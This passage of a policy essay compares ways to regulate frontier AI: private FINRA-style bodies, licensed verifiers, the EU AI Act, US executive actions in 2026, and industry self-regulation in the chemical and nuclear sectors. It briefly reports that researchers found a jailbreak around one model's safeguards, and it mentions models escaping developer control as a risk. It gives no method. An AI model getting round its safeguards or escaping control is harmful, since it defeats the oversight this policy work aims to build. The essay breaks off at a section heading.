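Some of the work could begin without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act. The developers could write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. But CAISI would need to be stronger. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. CAISI will have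 trouble finding people who understand the models if everyone who has worked at a leading lab is ruled out.

### A model that crosses a biological-risk threshold

Thomas gives an example of how his proposed body would handle a dangerous model. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A company develops a model that scores above a set level on the body's biological-risk benchmark. This doesn't ban the model, but it triggers further duties.
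2. The company runs a specified set of additional safety tests and submits the results before release.
3. If the results are inadequate, the company has to add safeguards or the body blocks the release.
4. Suppose the company releases the model anyway. The body can suspend the model and fine the company, and both penalties have the force of federal law.
5. If the body does nothing, the supervising agency can sue to have the model suspended.
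6. The company can appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and then to a federal court.

In July Thomas revised the plan so that the private body would handle most inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the agency would concentrate on large fines and on suspending models after release. He also extended the tests to models that a company uses only internally. This closes an important gap, because a model can attack outside systems before its developer sells it.

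The example doesn't cover what happens to the model during an appeal. A broker's appeal to the SEC generally pauses a fine or suspension, but not an expulsion. Pausing an AI suspension in the same way could allow a model that helps people make pathogens to stay online for months. But if the suspension stayed in place and later proved mistaken, the company could lose a large part of the model's commercial life.

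Suspension also works only if the company runs the model on servers it controls. If it has published the model's parameters, people will keep using their copies whatever the body decides. Oversight of these open-weight models therefore has to rely almost entirely on steps 2 and 3.

### Licensed regulators that compete

Thomas's plan gives one organization a great deal of power. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, proposed spreading the work among competing private regulators. A government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license regulators that could show how they would achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose and pay a licensed regulator. These regulators would be separate businesses, unlike FINRA, which its members help to run.

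Competition might produce better and cheaper tests, since regulators could win customers by finding them. But companies might also choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks once shopped around for credit ratings. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's license, but it would first have to discover the leniency. Thomas objects that this would require the government to run its own tests, so two sets of experts would do the same work.

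This objection is more serious for some harms than for others. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it can't judge a regulator of biological risk this way, because there may be no engineered pandemics for years under a bad regulator and then one that kills millions. Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to frequent, measurable harms than to the rare catastrophes that Thomas's body would mainly address.

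Hadfield has since supported a version that puts less pressure on developers to take part. She and Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, describe "independent verification organizations" that would compete for government licenses and test AI systems. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a developer who submitted to verification had taken reasonable care, unless a victim proved otherwise. Fathom expects that insurers could also charge verified companies less and that large customers could insist on verification.

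California's SB 813 takes a similar approach. A state commission would set standards and license the verifiers, and companies that passed would get some protection in court. Thomas made two criticisms of the bill in April 2026, when it was still pending. The first was that AI companies would have no direct part in setting the standards, but the commission could consult them without giving them a vote, and some people would consider their exclusion an advantage. The second, that a company could decline to take part, is much harder to answer. Protection from lawsuits is also least useful in a catastrophe, which would probably bankrupt the company anyway.

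Another plan, which Thomas calls private governance, is meant to make companies watch one another. The government would certify several private bodies, and a company that joined one would get a liability shield. If a body lost its certification because of one member's carelessness, every member would lose the shield. This gives companies a reason to avoid lax bodies and careless partners. But the plan also allows small bodies for specialized uses, and companies in a body with only two or three members would face little peer pressure.

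### The European Union's mix

The European Union has gone further than the United States in combining public law with rules that others write. Its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, sets the general duties. A code of practice explains what those duties mean for developers of general-purpose models, and private standards bodies write the technical details for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring.

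The act puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The safety chapter covers biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers set their own limits for acceptable risk and have to justify them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

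Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, as did several smaller companies. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was an original signatory.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

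The private standards have gone less well. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing "harmonised standards" for high-risk AI systems, and courts and regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the act. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and wanted them in 2025, but the committees fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on those dates in May 2026.

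Thomas takes Europe's reliance on private standards as a sign that other systems are converging on his model. But private rule-writers delayed the binding law for high-risk systems by more than a year, which counts against him. The code was only about two months late. Its drafters worked under a public office and had little choice about finishing, since developers' duties started in August 2025 with or without a code. Europe's experience supports asking outside experts to draft the details, but because public authorities handle enforcement there, it offers little evidence on whether companies should police one another.

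### Do constitutional limits remove the speed advantage?

Under a US constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private body power to coerce companies unless public officials keep control over how it uses that power. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that this limit undermines the main reason for having such a body. Close government control brings the approvals, hearings and delays that the body was supposed to avoid, while loose control lets private people exercise public power without enough accountability.

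Frazier supports this with the history of the SEC. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1938 Congress extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor.

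The exchanges did not govern themselves well enough to keep this freedom. They fixed brokers' commissions, which made trading expensive. In the late 1960s brokerages also took on more trades than their clerks could process, and many firms failed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Most rule changes now needed its approval, and it could rewrite the private rules and review more disciplinary decisions.

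The courts may require closer government supervision. FINRA had ordered the brokerage Alpine Securities to stop certain practices, accused it of ignoring the order thousands of times and tried to expel it through a fast procedure. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, that expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision was probably unconstitutional, and it barred FINRA from doing so. The preliminary ruling was narrow. It let FINRA continue its hearing and did not strike down its rule-making or its other penalties.

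For AI, the decision matters most for the suspension in step 4 of Thomas's example. If a company could sell only models that the private body had cleared, blocking its main model might hurt it almost as much as expulsion hurts a broker. The body could probably still run the tests and recommend a suspension, but the agency might have to approve the suspension first.

Federal regulation of horse racing shows that some of these problems are easy to fix. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority because the Federal Trade Commission could reject its rules but not change them. About six weeks later, Congress gave the commission that power. Problems with enforcement have been harder to fix. In 2024 the same court objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish people, although other appeals courts had upheld the law.

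Frazier's remedy is to split the AI regulator into several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows its subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would develop and run tests. The agencies would make coercive decisions, such as suspending a model, or would have to review them promptly before they took effect. CAISI would decide which models counted as frontier models and set minimum standards for the tests, so companies would gain less by seeking out a lenient examiner.

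Thomas published his July design two weeks before Frazier's article, but it covers much of the same ground. He accepts that the agency must approve every new rule, and he would let it edit rules and enforce them directly. To stop the agency from taking over, the statute would limit which subjects it could edit rules on, require it to give reasons and allow companies to challenge it in court. He also finds committees of several agencies cumbersome, which counts against Frazier's plan. One general-purpose model can raise cyber and biological risks at once, so its developer would need clearance from several bodies. And no existing agency has much experience with models that escape their developers' control.

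The two plans are more alike than the argument makes them seem, since in both, private experts do the testing and officials make the final decision. Frazier is probably right that government control tends to grow. But the 1975 law that expanded the SEC's control also created the fast track for minor rule changes. Government control may therefore slow punishments much more than technical updates, which an AI regulator most needs to make quickly.

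The proposal is weakest on which changes count as minor. In April Thomas wanted changes to benchmarks and test procedures to take effect at once. In July he wrote that no private rule can take effect without government approval, so a fast track is possible only if an updated benchmark doesn't count as a new rule. A harder biological test could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, and the product's developer would certainly say that the test was a new rule.

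Congress could avoid the delegation problem by giving a public agency the same advantages. Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, exempt an agency from ordinary pay scales and rule-making procedures and fund it through industry fees. He doubts it would, because good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. His case for a private body therefore depends partly on his judgment of what Congress is willing to do.

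### When the president controls the supervisor

Government supervision has also become more political. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that any new AI regulator would answer to the White House.

Thomas thinks this strengthens the case for a private body, because the president couldn't fire its board. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But the president would still control the agency that approves the body's rules and budget and can veto new governors. A president who wanted weak rules could have the agency reject strong ones, and the board could do little about it.

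Gadinis prefers the way accountants write international accounting standards. In 1973 professional bodies set up a standards committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first quarter century. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Gadinis wants a similar board to write requirements for AI labs and independent auditors to check whether the labs meet them.

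This would protect the content of the rules from any one president. But accounting standards bind companies only because governments choose to adopt them. An American law that automatically made an AI board's future standards binding, with no official able to reject them, would conflict with the nondelegation doctrine. Gadinis's plan seems to work best for standards that each government can adopt or refuse.

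### Design questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

Even people who accept the FINRA model disagree about how to build it. Soon after the Hassabis and Bessent plans became public, the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), which sets out unresolved questions in five areas: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

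They don't think a public majority on the board is enough to ensure independence, because the public members' interests can shift over time. FINRA's request in November shows that the majority itself can be temporary. They want AI companies to pay for shared testing equipment but not for the process that defines what "safe" means. Research organizations and civil rights groups, not the companies, would do the evaluations. Thomas would instead fund the body he proposes through a charge on companies that rent out computing power. This would weaken any one developer's influence, but the money would still come from the wider industry.

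FINRA's example is of little help in deciding how to protect secrets. A broker's records seldom matter to national security, but tests of an AI model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies.

Nguyen and colleagues want the organization to decide before testing starts which results it will publish, which it will share only with the developer and which it will classify. Intelligence officials could help make the tests more realistic but wouldn't write them.

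Frazier thinks other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one the US government runs alone, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to distrust an American body funded by AI companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Both could be right, since a body can be independent of the US government and still depend on the industry.

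Evaluators also need reliable access to the models. Companies now grant it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse. The Council's experts would put several years of funding and access in one contract, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They want evaluation to become a stable career, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a lab next year has a reason to judge it leniently.

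Measurement may be the hardest problem, because researchers don't yet know how to test frontier models reliably. Benchmarks soon become too easy for the models, and a developer can change a model after it passes. The experts would therefore certify a company's testing process, keep monitoring its models, and describe early results as provisional. In Thomas's biological example, a high score would still justify more tests, but a low score wouldn't show that the model was safe.

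## Are private rules faster than public ones?

Advocates of company leadership and of an industry body both assume that private groups write rules faster than governments do. Thomas, for example, counts speed among the main advantages of an industry body. Engineers who know a product can plausibly draft a rule for it quickly, but people also have to agree on the draft, consult those it affects and give them time to prepare.

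Nobody seems to have collected systematic data on whether private rules are faster than public ones. A rough test is to take some well-documented rules of each kind and measure the time from when the problem was recognized to when the rule took effect.

### How long nine rules took

Each time in the table runs from an event that made the problem clear to specialists until the rule took effect. No single event did this for the FINRA rule or the California law, so their times start at the first formal proposal, which makes both look faster than they were. The time for the statute signed after the financial crisis ends at its signing, and the times for rules without legal force end when people signed or published them.

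| Rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment on frontier AI (company pledge) | April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills | September 29, 2026: companies sign | Under 6 months |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (treaty) | April 26, 1986: Chernobyl reactor explodes | October 27, 1986: takes effect | 6 months |
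| Pause on some recombinant DNA work (scientists) | June 1973: biologists at a conference ask for a study of the risks | July 1974: Berg's group publishes its letter | 13 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act on finance (US statute) | September 15, 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | July 21, 2010: president signs | 22 months |
| SB 53 on frontier AI (California statute) | February 2024: senator introduces an earlier bill, which the governor vetoes | January 1, 2026: takes effect | 23 months |
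| FINRA Rule 2165 on cheating of elderly investors | October 2015: FINRA publishes a proposal | February 2018: takes effect | 28 months |
| DNA screening protocol (companies) | July 2002: scientists report building poliovirus from synthetic DNA | November 2009: five companies adopt it | 7 years |
| Montreal Protocol (treaty) | June 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their ozone paper | January 1, 1989: takes effect | 14½ years |
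| ISO 20688-2 on gene synthesis (private standard) | July 2002, as for the DNA screening protocol | March 2024: ISO publishes it | 21½ years |

Private groups wrote five of these rules and governments wrote four. The times in both sets range from about six months to well over a decade, so the table gives little support to the idea that private rules are generally faster.

How quickly a rule is made may depend more on how much it demands than on who writes it. The nuclear convention mainly requires a country to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and only three countries had to accept it before it took effect. The Joint Commitment has no way to punish anyone. Berg's letter asked biologists to wait, which was much easier to write than the safety rules NIH finished two years later. The Montreal Protocol took far longer, but it made companies give up a profitable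 product.

The choice of starting date also makes a big difference. The Montreal treaty took less than four years if we count from May 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole. The DNA pause took three years instead of one if we count from 1971, when Berg postponed his own experiment. With only nine cases, changes like these could easily reverse a comparison of averages.

DNA screening is a better test because companies and governments faced the same problem. The companies were clearly faster, at least at writing a rule. They had a common protocol within about seven years of the poliovirus paper. In early 2026, more than 23 years after the paper, American and European proposals to make screening compulsory were still pending.

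But the formal private standard on the same subject took three times as long as the companies' protocol. ISO works by consensus among national standards bodies, and it says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. The European committees writing standards for the AI Act have had similar trouble. Standards bodies have to wait for many people to agree, so they move more slowly than a few companies that already do.

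Government supervision explains little of the delay in the FINRA case. Rule 2165 lets a broker temporarily hold back a payment when the broker suspects that someone is exploiting an elderly or vulnerable customer. FINRA took about a year to consult on the proposal and send it to the SEC. The SEC approved it in less than four months, and firms then had another year to prepare. Most of the time therefore went to steps that FINRA would probably have wanted anyway. Frazier may still be right to worry that public approval would cancel the speed of a private AI regulator.

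Private rules probably have a larger speed advantage in revision than in first drafting, as the quick repair of DNA screening software suggests. Few public bodies can move that fast, even with a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. For frontier AI, revising rules quickly could matter more than writing the first draft quickly.

### How much AI changes while a rule is pending

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

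If the trend continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this formula to rule-making processes of different lengths, starting from a time horizon of 27 hours. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

| Length of process | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.55 | About 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 10 times | 270 hours, or 7 working weeks |
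| 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 times | 2,700 hours, or more than a working year |
| 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times | 27,000 hours, or about 14 working years |

The SEC has sixty days to suspend a minor FINRA rule change, and ISO usually takes three years to develop a standard. An AI safety test that took that long to agree on would apply to models very different from the ones its designers had studied.

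This matters much more for some rules than for others. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours makes as much sense for a model that can work alone for a year as for one that can work alone for a day, but a test with a fixed list of questions could become useless in months. The calculation is therefore a good argument for letting someone update tests quickly, but a weaker one for letting companies write all the rules.

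Small errors in the doubling time also compound. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a 10 percent error in either direction would put growth over two years anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one plausible kind of error in the human times would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

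The trend might not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, reported that time horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies could no longer increase that share so fast. METR's November figure still works out to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by then. At the older rate, time horizons would grow 9 times during a two-year process, instead of 100 times.

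Task length is also only a rough proxy for danger. A model that can do a hundred times more bookkeeping is not proportionally more dangerous, but a small improvement at one difficult step could be enough to help someone make a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models. Hacking depends heavily on programming, so the trend is probably more informative about cyber risks than about biological ones.

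### What the US government did in 2026 without a statute

In spring 2026 the United States had no federal law on when a company could release a powerful AI model. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the government had to look for something it could use immediately.

A White House draft of an executive order would reportedly have asked companies to share their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. President Trump withdrew it on May 21 because he reportedly worried about competition from China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 asks for 30 days, and companies can refuse.

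The order left most details for later. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or the definition was too narrow. The order also stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets that statement as a sign that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

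Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic restrict two models that the company had released on June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 it applied export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

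The controls barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the models even inside the United States, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

It isn't clear that the shutdown prevented much harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. The jailbroken model also showed how to exploit one of the flaws, but so could every other model Anthropic tested. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the tests. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the jailbreak technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks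 harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Before Anthropic's models were available again, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On June 26 OpenAI gave access to around 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer systems. After more testing, the administration approved a wider launch, and everyone could use GPT-5.6 from July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*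 (2026).

The export controls came three days after Anthropic released its models, faster than any rule in the timing table. But the order covered two products from one company, and other developers could only guess what would get their own models restricted. Commerce could act so quickly only because it already had export-control powers. A new agency that first had to get its powers from Congress would have been much slower.

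Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without published rules. He writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but was still keeping it secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

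The charge seems mostly right about the practical effect. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already criticized the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rule-making. Still, two cases in one month don't prove that every later model needed permission. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

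The government's speed made its rules less predictable for companies. A company can plan much more easily for a strict rule it has read than for a lenient one that might change suddenly. The Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable 5 ban "chaotic", and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry missed the Biden administration's approach. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases.

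Some of this was avoidable. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing the level of capability or computing power that triggers a review, while keeping the tests classified. Developers would then know, before planning a launch, whether a model needed review. The government already publishes clear thresholds for exports of computer hardware.

The ban also prompted some private rule-writing. By June 30 Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google had started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The companies produced a first outline in less than three weeks, which supports the claim that industry can draft quickly. They did it after the government had shut down a product,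 which also supports Thomas's view that companies need pressure.

### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Governments could avoid some of this improvisation by writing rules before they need them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose this for international agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. They think the United States and China are too committed to competing with each other to accept binding limits now. A serious AI accident could change that, but probably only briefly, and negotiators starting from nothing might miss the opportunity.

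They want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements. Each draft would settle the scope, main duties and technical terms in advance. It would be divided into modules, so that governments could use the parts that fit a particular crisis, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a failure in the financial system. It would rely on existing institutions as far as possible. Governments could also agree beforehand on red lines, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger reporting or other emergency steps. They could work on a text before deciding whether to be bound by it, which should make the talks easier to start.

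Wilkinson and colleagues' example is the 2016 amendment that added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. A full American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, so they could finish relatively quickly once they were. But no sudden crisis forced that agreement, and the governments already had a treaty, a fund and decades of practice. The agreement also came seven years after the first proposals in 2009, so a good draft doesn't create the political will to adopt it.

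The nuclear convention in the timing table fits their argument better. In 1985, the year before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what countries should report after a radiation accident. Negotiators turned the guidelines into a binding treaty five months after the explosion. They would probably have needed longer if they had started without guidance on which accidents to report and what information to share.

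Rules written in a crisis can be bad ones. People are frightened, the facts are incomplete, and the most powerful countries or companies can push through what they already wanted. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, poorer countries had little say in new rules that affected them, and they warn that a crisis without preparation could produce a badly designed system. The Fable 5 order is a small example of a poorly fitted rule, since it was aimed at foreigners but also cut off every American user.

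Drafting rules in advance partly answers this objection, because experts can debate the details without rushing. But it helps little if they prepare for the wrong crisis. A treaty on AI-designed pathogens would be of little use against a swarm of agents that had taken over part of the internet, and adapting it in a hurry would mean rushing the details again. Separate modules reduce this risk, but the drafters still have to anticipate which ones will be needed.

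A crisis may also fail to produce agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast the financial crisis, in which major economies suffered together and finance ministries already worked with one another, with COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, but governments disagreed about its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. An AI accident could easily resemble COVID-19 if the United States and China blamed each other for it. And if the first serious accident were an engineered pandemic, even an excellent treaty would come too late for many people. Drafting rules in advance takes little effort and is still worth doing, but it is a poor reason to postpone rules that governments could adopt now.

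### What data would settle the question

Comparing public and private efforts to solve the same problem would provide better evidence. For each effort, researchers could record when specialists first documented the danger, when someone proposed a rule, when the rule took effect and when anyone first checked compliance. They would also need to include failed efforts. The timing table covers only completed rules, so it leaves out the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons and any standards that companies discussed but never wrote.

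The last of those dates is the most important and the hardest to find. The Dodd-Frank Act took 22 months to become law, but it left hundreds of detailed rules to federal agencies. Banks had until July 2015 to comply with one of the best known, the Volcker rule, which limits their trading for their own profit. Counted to that date, this part of the law took almost seven years. Private rules can be delayed in the same way. The DNA companies had a protocol in 2009, yet most providers still failed the MIT researchers' test 15 years later.

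The case for letting companies or industry bodies go first would be much stronger if private rules were usually enforced in practice sooner than public rules on the same problem. Governments would have less reason to wait for companies that were only quicker to announce rules. For the Joint Commitment, enforcement would date from the first time an outside auditor found a breach and made the company fix it.

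## Do companies keep voluntary promises under competition?

A company can sign a promise quickly, but it may not learn how much the promise holds it back until a rival gets ahead. Supporters of binding law expect many companies to break their promises at that point. Supporters of company leadership think customers, insurers and other firms in the industry can make companies keep them.

### A two-firm example

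Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each promised to spend extra months testing new models. Each can keep the promise and hold back, or break it and race. The table shows how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both companies race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't change these points, so both companies still do better by racing.

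Now suppose a company caught racing loses F points as a penalty, and inspectors catch it with probability p. The average penalty for racing is then p × F. Since racing was worth one extra point, holding back becomes the better choice once p × F is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, any penalty above 2 is enough. If they catch a tenth, the penalty has to be above 10, and if nobody checks, no penalty is large enough.

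The same formula applies to real fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million won't by itself deter a company that expects to gain more than that from a violation, even if the company is certain to be caught. If a company stood to gain $60 million by breaking a European rule and risked a $300 million fine, regulators would have to catch and fully punish more than one in five violations to deter it. Losing customers or researchers also counts as a penalty.

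The example leaves out that companies compete repeatedly. Suppose each company holds back until the other one races, and then races forever. A company that breaks its promise gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile as long as the company values each round at least half as much as the one before it. But this works only if companies can see each other's violations and expect more rounds. A company that thinks AI will soon build its own successors might expect one good lead to decide the competition, so the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter it.

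### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a safety program called Responsible Care the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association brought it to the United States in 1988. The association required its members to adopt codes of practice on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and transport. But members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check the reports, and the association didn't expel companies that fell behind.

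Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each release by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members of the program polluted more than other firms to begin with and improved more slowly.

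This doesn't quite show that the program failed, because the firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study using data through 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the program, possibly because joining alone improved members' reputations and so reduced the pressure on them to improve.

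The same two economists found that the program considerably reduced accidents, and the two-firm example suggests why. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its own workers, so the company already wants to prevent one and can use good advice on how, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. The voluntary program seems to have worked where members had their own reasons to follow it.

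In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require members to hire outside auditors to certify their management systems. This should make violations easier to detect. But a company can have a well-documented system for managing pollution and still pollute a lot. Companies also pay the auditors who certify them. Researchers have studied the certified program much less than the original one, so it is unclear how much the audits changed.

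Expelling members may matter too, because a firm that expects to break the rules has less reason to join a program that might publicly expel it. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programs in 2003. The forestry industry's program, which did expel members that broke its rules, tended to attract cleaner firms, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

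American reactor owners set up a much stricter program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year, and every American company that ran a commercial reactor joined. The institute inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include people who run other companies' reactors, and they are hard to fool because they do the same job themselves.

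After an inspection, the institute rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but has traditionally shown them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how strongly executives wanted to avoid a bad rating in front of their peers. The industry's own insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut down a plant.

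At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, criticism from the industry's own inspectors had little effect until the government acted. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry group, criticized the plant's management for years, but the company did little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then told the company's board how badly managed the plant was, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

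Plants did become more reliable. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. It's hard to say how much of this came from the institute. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners replaced equipment and earned more when their reactors kept running. Since every owner joined, there are no American reactors outside the program to compare with. The institute and the commission also both missed a very serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

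### Why the two programs turned out differently

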